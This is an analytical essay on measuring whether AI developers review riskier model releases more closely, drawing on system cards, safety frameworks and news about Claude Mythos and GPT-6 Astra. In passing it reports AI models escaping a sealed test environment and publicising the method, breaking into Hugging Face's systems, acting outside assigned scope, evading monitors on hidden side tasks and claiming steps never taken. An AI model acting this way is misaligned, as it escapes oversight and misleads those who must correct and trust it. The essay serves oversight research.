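# Measuring whether AI developers review riskier releases more closely

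## How an AI release is reviewed and what outsiders can see

Before an AI developer releases a large model, its staff test what the model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. They may also ask outside organisations to test it. Someone in the company then decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections. The release is the point at which a model, or a new configuration of it, becomes available to users, either the public or a few selected partners. Around that date, the developer usually publishes a system card (some companies say "model card"), which describes the model's capabilities, its safety tests and the release decision.

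Developers do most of this work in private, but they claim to review a model more closely when a wrong decision about it could do more harm. Outsiders would like to check this proportionality claim, which says that scrutiny rises with stakes. Scrutiny is the effort and authority a developer applies to checking a model before a decision about it, and stakes are how much harm could follow if that decision were wrong.

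Most of the AI releases that outsiders can watch are routine. A slightly better model replaces an earlier one, and if the developer missed something, the damage is probably small. Someone who watches twenty such launches go well learns how the company behaves when little is at stake. The greater worry is a later model that can do something no earlier one could. If the developer reviews riskier releases more closely, its routine record understates the care this model will get. If scrutiny stays the same, or falls because the company most wants to ship its most capable model before a rival does, the routine record should not reassure outsiders about this release.

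### What developers promise

Since 2023, some AI developers have set out their claim to review riskier releases more closely in safety frameworks, published policies that specify which capabilities trigger which safeguards and approvals. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund identify Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 as the first such framework, and count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes much the same approach, in which a company sets its risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular mitigations at each, and is prepared to pause if those mitigations are not in place.

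A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger requirements. OpenAI uses two, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. For cybersecurity, one way a model can reach Critical is by finding and exploiting "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-defended systems without human help.

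OpenAI's clearest statement that its safety requirements depend on risk came in August 2026, when it thought its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical cyber threshold. "Those requirements and expectations vary with the level of risk that we see," Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that its safeguards cover both research and deployment, and that it adjusts them according to "each model's capabilities, operating environment, and level of risk". It gave the example of monitoring, which it requires for training and evaluation runs that involve tools when a model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Once OpenAI decided that Astra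 might be Critical, it extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

These statements are mostly about safeguards, but only checking what a model does counts as scrutiny. A company could add locks and monitors as its models grow more dangerous without spending more time finding out what the models do. OpenAI did commit to more checking in Astra's case, saying it would scale up testing before any release, according to Axios in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

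### From checkpoint to system card

Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available to a small group of partners in April 2026. The model is a useful example of the review process because its *System Card* (2026) gives dates for several of the steps and describes some of Anthropic's mistakes.

Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints or, at Anthropic, snapshots, and staff do not run every test on the same one. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic ran automated tests on several snapshots and reported the highest score. It ran the slower tests on an earlier snapshot, from a variant without the usual harmlessness safeguards. These tests were red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help, and uplift trials, which measure how far people get with that help. Anthropic judged from the automated scores that the earlier snapshot was about as capable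 as the final model. Readers of the card can see that the tested and released versions differed, but they have to rely on Anthropic's judgement that the difference did not matter. The practice has also drawn criticism. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* relayed reports in 2025 that OpenAI ran some safety checks on earlier versions than the ones it released.

**Internal evaluations.** Developers publish results in the card but mostly don't report how much effort the evaluations took, and the figures they do give are imprecise. Anthropic wrote that its assessment of Mythos Preview's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) involved expert reading of "hundreds or thousands of transcripts" and many hundreds of hours of expert time. This disclosure is welcome, but the transcript range is too wide to compare with another model's. Staffing is even harder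 to see. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains, and outsiders could not determine whether it still existed.

**Internal deployment.** A developer's own staff and systems often start using a model weeks before release. Anthropic had allowed this for earlier models as soon as the tests it ran during training looked acceptable. Mythos Preview seemed capable enough that the company added a 24-hour block on using it in agentic tools, which let a model carry out tasks such as writing and running code by itself. During the block, only a small group could use the model while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Research leadership reviewed the team's recommendation, the company lifted the block, and internal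 use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic published these facts 42 days later, on 7 April.

On the same day, 24 February, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its RSP, which introduced Risk Reports, regular assessments of the combined risk from all its models. Outsiders may not learn about an internal model early from these reports. As Williams and Freund explain, a Risk Report covers an internal model only when Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, and the most capable model in the last report before the Mythos card was the older Claude Opus 4.6.

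On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It released the model 27 days later. Outsiders rarely have a dated threshold finding like this from which to measure the time to release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment evaluations that could block internal use, and a period of restricted use before wider access, but gives no date or length for either.

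These early stages have become more important. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," wrote Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, in a post that Axios quoted in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). He had a recent example in the OpenAI models that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test that July. OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If the serious checking moves into training, counting the days before release will miss a growing part of it.

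**External testing.** Developers give some outside organisations access before release. Private testers include METR, which measures how well models carry out long technical tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage. The main government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI has evaluated OpenAI's models for cyber and chemical-biological capabilities. AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025, in a continuous programme not tied to one launch. Continuous testing may well be better for safety, but outsiders then have no start date to compare with a release date.

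Public information about these tests varies by model. In its general account of external testing for Mythos Preview, Anthropic mentioned the risks studied but described the testers only as "various external groups, including government organizations", although it named a few elsewhere in the card. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic named METR and reported that METR's findings matched its own. Astra's testers included AISI and Apollo. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that AISI found the model took actions outside its assigned scope in a minority of cases, even after testers had spelled out the scope.

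Developers give outside testers access voluntarily, and some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that evaluators "have to stay on [the companies'] good side". This gives evaluators a reason not to complain publicly about short testing windows, so their silence is weak evidence that access conditions were good. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding this work while doubts remain about the science and the evaluators' independence.

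At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, collect internal comments and pass the material to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the risk decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. Outsiders see the conclusion and a version of the reasoning, but seldom the drafts, the objections or how close the decision was.

Outsiders can also misjudge the reason for a release decision. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, but stated in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had not required this. Someone who had read only the RSP would not have predicted this decision, which was the most consequential one in the system card.

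**Release and system card.** Even the release date depends on how "release" is defined. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview "has not been released", since only partners could use it. A researcher who followed that usage would exclude one of the highest-stakes models from the data. Companies also release one model in several forms, as Anthropic (2026) did with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations that share a system card.

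Developers revise the cards after publication. OpenAI's log for the Astra card has entries on three dates in September 2026, including a corrected set of health scores and a fuller account of the limits of its alignment tests. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the alignment risk in the summary of the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 card from "low" to "very low", because the summary had not matched the body. In the Fable 5.1 card Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low", this time because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Anyone who compares ratings across cards needs to save each version and read the change log to tell corrections from changes in the developer's assessment.

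### Proportionate, sufficient, effective

People who ask whether a developer "takes safety seriously" are often asking three questions at once: whether its scrutiny of releases is proportionate, sufficient and effective. Scrutiny is proportionate if it rises with the stakes, which can be checked by comparing releases. It is sufficient if it meets an outside standard, the amount of checking needed to catch the failures that matter. It is effective if the findings can change what the company does.

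A developer can give riskier models more review without giving them enough. If it spends one day on a harmless model and two on a very dangerous one, its review increases with risk but may still be badly inadequate. A developer that spends three months on every model doesn't adjust its review to risk, yet it may be the safer company. Even a long, careful review achieves little if the launch date is fixed regardless of what the review finds.

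Anthropic introduced its 24-hour check because the model looked unusually capable, so scrutiny did rise with the stakes. But the check was not sufficient. Anthropic later wrote that it had missed the most worrying behaviours, which were found only through monitored internal use. In one case, an early version that had been told to try to escape a sealed test computer did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. The check ended in a recommendation to proceed, and the company did, so outsiders cannot tell from this whether a bad result would have stopped the deployment.

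A delay or restriction is better evidence that findings matter, although its cause can be hard to establish. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the pause alongside the Critical finding on Astra and the framework's commitments, and quoted the company as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems. Both accounts may be true, but a company acts on the proportionality claim only if it slows down because a model looks dangerous, rather than in reaction to an accident. OpenAI, the party under review, also concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

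The proportionality claim is the easiest of the three to test from outside because it only requires comparing releases, without an agreed standard of safety. Outsiders can't see the scrutiny itself, so they have to compare observable indicators of it. Review duration is how long a developer spends checking a model before deciding whether to release it. External testing time is how long an outside evaluator can use the model before release. Sign-off requirements cover who has to approve the decision and how senior or independent they are. Documentation is how much the developer publishes about its tests, their results and the reasons for its decision.

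## Deciding which releases are more dangerous

To see whether these indicators rise with the stakes, an outsider first has to rank the releases by danger. The developer's own risk ratings come from the same review the outsider is trying to measure, so they are not an independent basis for the ranking.

### What stakes are

Google DeepMind (2025) describes its framework as "designed to address risks in proportion to their severity". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A release has high stakes if a wrong decision about it could plausibly lead to harm on this scale. Several things tend to accompany high stakes and are easy to mistake for them.

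A model can improve a great deal without becoming more dangerous in a given field, so an outsider has to look at the dangerous fields one by one rather than rely on general capability. Astra was far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at hacking, but OpenAI scored the two models at 0.528 and 0.529 on a virus-design test.

Novelty is a poor guide too. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, an existing model. Letting customers retrain an old model, on the other hand, can make it more dangerous without giving it a new name, and OpenAI counts a change like that as a deployment its framework may cover. Publicity is also unreliable. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 that had never been launched. Commercial importance is misleading as well. A cheap,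 fast model such as GPT-6 Luna may matter more to a company's revenue than its most powerful one, yet OpenAI put Luna a full level below Astra for cybersecurity.

It is also better for an outsider to judge a model with its safeguards off, because a release decision can be wrong if the safeguards fail. If the outsider judged it with safeguards on, the stakes would look lower the more the developer relied on its filters, and people would have less reason to check those filters.

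### Four ways to rank releases

One way to compare releases is by the risk thresholds their developers find they have reached. Developers can test versions of a model that the public never gets, including ones that don't refuse dangerous requests, and their thresholds concern harm rather than general ability. But the scale is coarse. OpenAI's first framework had four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical), and its second has only High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, concedes that any decent model would now rate at least Medium, but argues that the fuller scale made it easier to think about how models differ. OpenAI has rated GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all High for cybersecurity, so outsiders can't use the ratings to rank them. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added levels in some domains in April 2026, which it calls "Tracked Capability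 Levels".

Threshold findings also don't carry over between companies. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra has no counterpart in Anthropic's RSP, because offensive hacking is not one of the RSP's four threats and so has no threshold or formal rating there. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document of that name, notes that hacking was still the biggest single reason for changes in that document.

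**Independent capability scores** allow finer comparisons when the same tester gives two models the same tasks. Irregular, a security company, set Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. But which model scores higher can depend on the test. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that Astra was better than Sol at rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, reaching 83% of the published performance against Sol's 69%, but scored lower on another test (61.6% against 67.6%).

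Scores can also mislead when a model refuses to answer. On one of OpenAI's own tests of hands-on biological knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, to get an upper bound on what the model knew, the score was 90%. Tests can also become less useful over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public hacking test, even at the lowest effort setting, so no later model can score higher. OpenAI suspects that some of this score came from memory, because in one task Astra failed with the flaw it had been given and then recalled a different known flaw that worked.

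"Independent" is a relative term here as well. Irregular and SecureBio ran the tests, but OpenAI published the results in its own system card.

Outsiders can usually see a model's **breadth of access** without testing anything. It bears directly on harm, since a dangerous model offers more chances for misuse with a million users than with fifty. On its own it is nearly useless as a measure of danger, because a harmless model can have many users. Developers also set access after seeing what a model can do, so a ranking by access alone would put Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability, below a routine chatbot update.

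Users can also have different levels of access to the same model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with default settings completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit. Under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%.

When a new model is much more capable than the previous one, the developer can learn less about it from experience with earlier models. If Anthropic releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report, its rules require it to publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis.

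It is hard to decide which previous model to use when measuring a release's jump in capability, and the choice can change the result. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at developing exploits but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. A release that is only slightly more capable than a dangerous model is also still dangerous. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which is reassuring only to the extent that Fable 5 was safe. A developer could also make a large advance through a series of releases whose individual jumps are too small to attract attention. The jump is best used as a measure of how uncertain the developer should be, alongside an estimate of the harm.

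### When the review produces the rating

Suppose a developer releases twenty equally dangerous models. For reasons unrelated to risk, it reviews ten of them for three months and the other ten for a week. Reviewers find the danger nine times in ten in a long review and three times in ten in a short one.

The developer then rates twelve models High, nine after long reviews and three after short ones. It gives the other eight a lower rating, seven of them after short reviews. All twenty models are equally dangerous, but an outsider who compares ratings with review times will find that 75% of the High models had a long review, against 12.5% of the rest. The company will therefore seem to match its effort to the risk very well, even though eight dangerous models are in use with ratings that are too low, mostly because their reviews were too short.

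A developer acting in good faith can still underrate a risky release and review it too lightly. Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model first goes through automated tests with preset warning scores. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results, and if no result has crossed its warning score, the group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action. It can instead ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. This is sensible triage, since months of laboratory work on every minor update would be excessive. But if the automated tests miss a dangerous capability, the model gets both a low rating and a short review. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, so such misses are to be expected.

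Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview contains a milder version of this circularity. Anthropic reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that these did not pose significant risks "for a model at this capability level". It added that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models, which is a version of the proportionality claim. However, Anthropic judged the capability level partly from its evaluations, and its evaluation process was one of those with errors. It had other evidence, including weeks of internal use, so the conclusion may well be right, but an outsider can't use the low rating as independent evidence that the errors were harmless.

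A shallow review can also push a rating up if the developer gives the higher rating whenever it can't rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI was still testing Astra in August when it warned that it could not rule out Critical capability. Anthropic was also unsure about Mythos 5, but judged that the model did not cross CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Before using a rating, an outsider therefore needs to know how the developer rates a model when it isn't sure.

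The solution is a danger rating that the review cannot influence. A developer could publish one before the main testing starts, based on the scores of early checkpoints and the access it plans to give. Anthropic privately made this kind of judgement before its 24-hour check of Mythos Preview. The nearest public example is OpenAI's August warning about Astra. The warning was not fully independent of the review, because it came from several days of internal evaluations, but OpenAI stated its view of the risk before it had finished the review.

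Outsiders could also make their own ranking by running the same tests with the same effort on every public model after its release. They could write down the ranking before looking at how long each review took. Equal effort is important because external evaluators who get longer access before a release will probably find more. A ranking based on their findings would again depend on review time, this time the evaluators' instead of the developer's. This method also doesn't work for models like Mythos 5, which most outsiders can't use.

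### Three hard cases

Claude Mythos Preview hardly stands out under the RSP. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low and that the risk from misalignment was very low, though higher than for earlier models. No RSP rating covered the model's most alarming ability, which was finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Judging by access wouldn't mark it as more dangerous either, because access was narrow. Only the jump in capability would, since Anthropic described it as larger than for most previous releases.

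The system card runs to over 240 pages for a model that few people could use, but its length shouldn't be used to judge the danger, because documentation is one of the indicators of scrutiny. If a long card counts as a sign of both high stakes and close review, the two measures will agree whatever the company did.

The case is confusing mainly because Anthropic made two decisions, one to give the model to partners and one not to release it to the public. A public release would have had much higher stakes, and part of the review was about that option. For instance, Anthropic assessed the risk from novel biological weapons if it released the model to the public. Someone who rates only the limited release will therefore find a surprising amount of scrutiny for the number of users.

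In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of model weights in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are filters that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. In Anthropic's apps, when a filter triggers, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, and by those scores it would be ranked as much safer than Mythos 5.

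Without safeguards, the public release would become the more dangerous of the two, because both have the same abilities and the public includes many more people who might misuse them. Anthropic wrote that breaking Fable 5's hacking safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The filters target misuse and do less to stop a model that acts badly on its own. Anthropic noted that general release created new ways for such behavior to cause harm, and added two to its analysis: the model might undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions within major governments.

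The filters are what make Fable 5 acceptable, and if they work, the partners have the more dangerous product. This is a fair objection, but stakes depend on what happens if the developer is wrong. With Fable 5, the developer has to be right about the filters as well as the model, which is a reason to expect more checking of Fable 5, mostly of its filters.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. The release's overall danger level should be its highest rating. An average would be meaningless, because someone who uses the model to attack a power grid doesn't need it to be good at biology.

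The evidence for the Critical rating came mostly from inside OpenAI. The company's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a hardened browser and operating system, and ordinary research tools, then supervised without helping. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that the browser build lacked some of the official version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained elevated privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

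Irregular's results were less dramatic. Astra found unknown flaws in browsers and phones, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Because OpenAI defines Critical largely in terms of hardened targets, someone with only Irregular's results might have rated Astra only High. Astra had web access and up to 64 helper agents in OpenAI's test but no public internet access in Irregular's, so OpenAI's finding seems the better guide to what the model can do with full resources. A company also has less reason to exaggerate a rating that brings delay and extra safeguards, although a reputation for power can help sell a model.

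### Whether a release is still the right unit

Astra's rating also mattered before anyone outside OpenAI could use the model. OpenAI described two routes to severe harm, misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and noted that the second also applies during internal development. This had already happened in the Hugging Face break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), an unreleased model other than Astra was responsible, and OpenAI is now rewriting its framework. A table of releases would omit that incident because the model had not been released.

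Testing can itself be dangerous. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* quotes the UK AI Security Institute as reporting "sustained, potentially harmful activity" during an evaluation of Mythos 5 in which the model had its normal safeguards removed and was deliberately given internet access.

Developers also use some models internally without releasing them. On 15 July 2026, the cut-off date for the August Risk Report, Anthropic's most capable model was the internal "Model 2". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, another commentary on the report, quotes the company as describing it as "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff were therefore working with a model at least as dangerous as its most restricted release, and an outsider counting releases would not have known about it.

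The Risk Reports cause the opposite problem because they cover many models together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets separate rules for the reports' timing and external review. SiliconANGLE reported that the August edition was 186 pages long and that a new one comes out every three to six months. The reports involve real scrutiny, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of it went to Mythos 5 and how much to Opus 4.8. System cards can also combine models. OpenAI covered GPT-6 Sol and Luna in an appendix to the Astra card, although it rated both a level lower than Astra for cybersecurity.

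Ideally, a comparison would look at each decision a developer makes about a model, because starting a large training run, letting staff use the model, giving it to partners and opening it to the public each have their own stakes. Outsiders rarely get dates for the first two, so the comparison has to start from releases, though it can include earlier decisions that the developer has dated. It should credit Risk Reports to the company rather than to any one model. When two releases share a review, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do, it should count the shared part once, so that a single piece of work doesn't look like two examples of careful practice.

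### A short rubric

The following scale rates a release by both the worst thing the model could help someone do without safeguards and who can use it. It uses OpenAI's distinction between amplifying known ways of causing severe harm and creating new ones.

- **Level 1:** the model adds little to any route to severe harm, whoever has access.
- **Level 2:** it amplifies known routes, and only staff or selected partners have access.
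- **Level 3:** it amplifies known routes and the public has access, or it opens new routes and only staff or selected partners have access.
- **Level 4:** it opens new routes and the public has access.

A plus sign marks a large jump in ability over the best model that the same users already had. The comparison is with that model because the jump is meant to indicate how much experience the developer has with those users and that level of ability.

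| Release (2026) | Worst ability, safeguards off | Access | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | New routes (hacking) | Partners | 3+ |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | New routes (hacking) | Partners | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5, June | New routes (hacking) | Public | 4+ |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | New routes (hacking) | Public | 4+ |
| GPT-6 Sol, September | Known routes (hacking, biology) | Public | 3 |

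The levels only rank the releases, so a 4 is not twice as dangerous as a 2. Some of the ties are debatable. GPT-6 Sol and Mythos 5 share a level because GPT-6 Sol has more users and Mythos 5 has more dangerous abilities, but a reader who cares most about the worst case would put Mythos 5 higher. For the Claude models, "new routes" is a judgement based on Anthropic's descriptions of the models' hacking ability, since the RSP has no rating to use.

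The ability column still depends heavily on what developers found in their own reviews, so some circularity remains. This matters little for the four models in the top ability class, because a shallow review could not have rated them too low. GPT-6 Sol's rating is less certain, since a longer review might have raised it. A test of proportionality also needs releases at levels 1 and 2, and none of these five is that low. Ratings at those levels will be more doubtful still, because a dangerous model would also be rated low if its developer had barely reviewed it.

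## How long review takes

Review duration is harder to measure than it looks. The calculation needs only two dates, but a review has no official beginning or end, and developers publish different dates for different models. An outsider can measure the same review as one day or six weeks long, depending on which dates they pick.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The earliest possible point to start timing a review is the first checkpoint that staff test. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview's alignment throughout post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, so timing from the first tested checkpoint would include all of that work. It would also include a lot of time when the company was mainly building the model.

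Measuring from the final checkpoint avoids this problem but leaves out work staff did on earlier versions. For Mythos Preview, the measured time would exclude the slowest tests in the review, the red-teaming and uplift trials for biological weapons, which Anthropic ran on an earlier snapshot because they took longer.

Internal deployment is a natural starting point for measuring review time because the model can do harm from that day on. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that use inside a company could itself pose unacceptable risks, and that developers should test for dangerous capabilities earlier. A long gap between internal use and release gives staff more time to notice problems, but it also gives the model more time to cause them. On this measure, a company that lets its staff use a model before checking anything would score better than one that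 tests for a month, allows internal use and releases a week later. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back a public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use.

Review time can also be measured from the date a developer finds that a model has crossed, or might have crossed, a capability threshold. This start date fits the proportionality claim best because it is when the developer learns that the stakes are high. However, it leaves out the testing that led to the finding. Low-risk releases also never have such a date, so an outsider who used only this measure couldn't compare them with riskier ones.

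Choosing an end point is hard too. A review can only influence the decision to release before the company makes it, so the ideal end point is the day of that decision. Companies seldom publish that date, so outsiders usually use the release date instead.

### Mythos Preview: one day or 42

By the shortest measure, Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours, before using it internally. Its team replayed a week of coding requests from staff to see how the model would handle them, and checked whether it was hiding dangerous abilities by underperforming on tests. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the company's most important cryptographic keys, and it refused. The team found that the model was better than its predecessor at carrying out hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes claimed to have taken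 steps it hadn't. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals.

Anthropic later gave several reasons why this review missed the worst behaviour. The time limit encouraged staff to look for the most blatant failures. The automated tests also couldn't imitate very long working sessions, and the small group with access couldn't use the model in as many ways as the whole company would. A week-long review with the same tools and the same few people might therefore have missed the same things. Anthropic also wants to rehearse the tests on an earlier snapshot next time, to sort out technical problems before the day of the review.

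The 42 days from the start of internal use on 24 February to the system card on 7 April exclude the 24-hour review, which ended before internal use began. They include the monitored use that revealed the serious problems and several changes Anthropic made to the model's training in response. Partners therefore got a different version in April from the one staff had started using in February, and nobody tested the final version for the full 42 days. Some partners had tried the model in a small pilot before the card came out, so the first outside use came less than 42 days after internal use began.

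If review time is measured until general release, a model that hasn't been released has no final review time. AI Futures Notes counted four months without a public release of Mythos, with no end date. It is better to record the duration for such a model as "at least" the time so far than to drop it from the data, because dropping it would remove the models that developers held back longest.

### Astra's 28 days

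OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, 28 days after concluding on the evening of 6 August that it might be Critical. The 28 days do not include the evaluations that led to that conclusion.

On 7 August OpenAI stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and expanded its tests of whether the safeguards would withstand attack. By 18 August some Astra training and evaluations met the new rules, but many other tasks were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, but the security work may still have slowed the testing for part of the period. If so, Astra received less scrutiny on some of those 28 days than it would have on ordinary working days.

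OpenAI's two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns, Fortune reported. The two weeks probably weren't part of Astra's review, although OpenAI's framework had committed it to a pause once a model became Critical. OpenAI was already writing about the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it probably began by 4 August, at least two days before the finding. A separate large training run stayed on hold until 28 August. According to OpenAI, the larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, so restarting one is weak evidence of how carefully the company checked the version it released six days later.

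OpenAI spent some of the period finding out what Astra could do. Because Astra might have memorized parts of the public hacking test ExploitBench, OpenAI built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI at first could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra did. OpenAI also built several of its alignment tests after Astra's training had finished, but did not say when.

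The end date is also slightly uncertain. OpenAI announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September in its *Safety overview* (2026). But according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", so the interval was a little longer than 28 days for most users.

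| Clock | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the check before internal use | 24 hours | Unknown |
| Internal use to release | 42 days | Unknown |
| Threshold finding to release | No threshold for hacking | 28 days |
| Final checkpoint to release | Unknown | Unknown |

The 42 days and the 28 days measure different things, and no row of the table has a figure for both models. The difference between them is therefore not evidence for or against proportionality. It does not show that Astra, the riskier release because it went to the public, got less review than Mythos Preview, which went only to partners.

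### The report of "just days"

The best-known claim about review duration comes from the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it spent on safety tests. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said staff and testing groups got "just days" for evaluations, with fewer resources and less thorough tests. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while the newer and more capable o3 had days. The sources attributed the change to competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI.

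The two numbers may not measure the same thing. GPT-4 was in testing for six months, while the days reported for o3 are how long testers had with the model, and a six-month process can include many testers who get a week each. If the numbers are comparable, they are strong evidence against the proportionality claim, because review time fell steeply while capability rose. OpenAI could presumably also reuse tests on o3 that it had to invent for GPT-4. Still, eight people is a lot of sources for a story like this, and they complained about thoroughness as well as speed, which reusing old tests would not explain.

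When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. The framework describes what OpenAI intends to do with every model, so it can't show how long anyone spent reviewing o3.

It remains unclear whether OpenAI's own testers have more time now than they had in April 2025. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, compiled by Michael Chen (miclchen), lists METR as getting access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release. Astra had its 28 days in 2026. Both periods are much longer than "just days", but neither is the same measurement as in the original complaint, because the first is an outside tester's access and the second is the time after a threshold finding.

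### Days are not effort

The length of a review is a poor measure of the work that went into it. METR had GPT-5 for four weeks but worked on it for three. A developer can also put many people on a short review. Suppose that in Anthropic's 24-hour check, each of twelve sets of tests had its own team of three people, who each worked for ten hours. That would be 360 hours of work, about what one person does in nine weeks. If a company gave the same model to one part-time reviewer for two months, it would report a review sixty times as long that took less work.

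**Staff hours** would be a better measure if developers published them precisely. The "many hundreds of hours" that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview cover only alignment and exclude, for example, work on biological weapons. Even insiders may not know the total. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that it was hard to tell who was working on what.

**Computing** accounts for more of the review effort as AI systems do more of the checking. OpenAI estimates that its monitors use about 20% as much computing as the model activity they watch, though this varies widely by task. If the company published that percentage for every model, outsiders could see whether it watches dangerous models more intensively. But the percentage wouldn't show the total amount of checking, and monitoring is partly a safeguard, since it can stop a model as well as reveal what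 it does.

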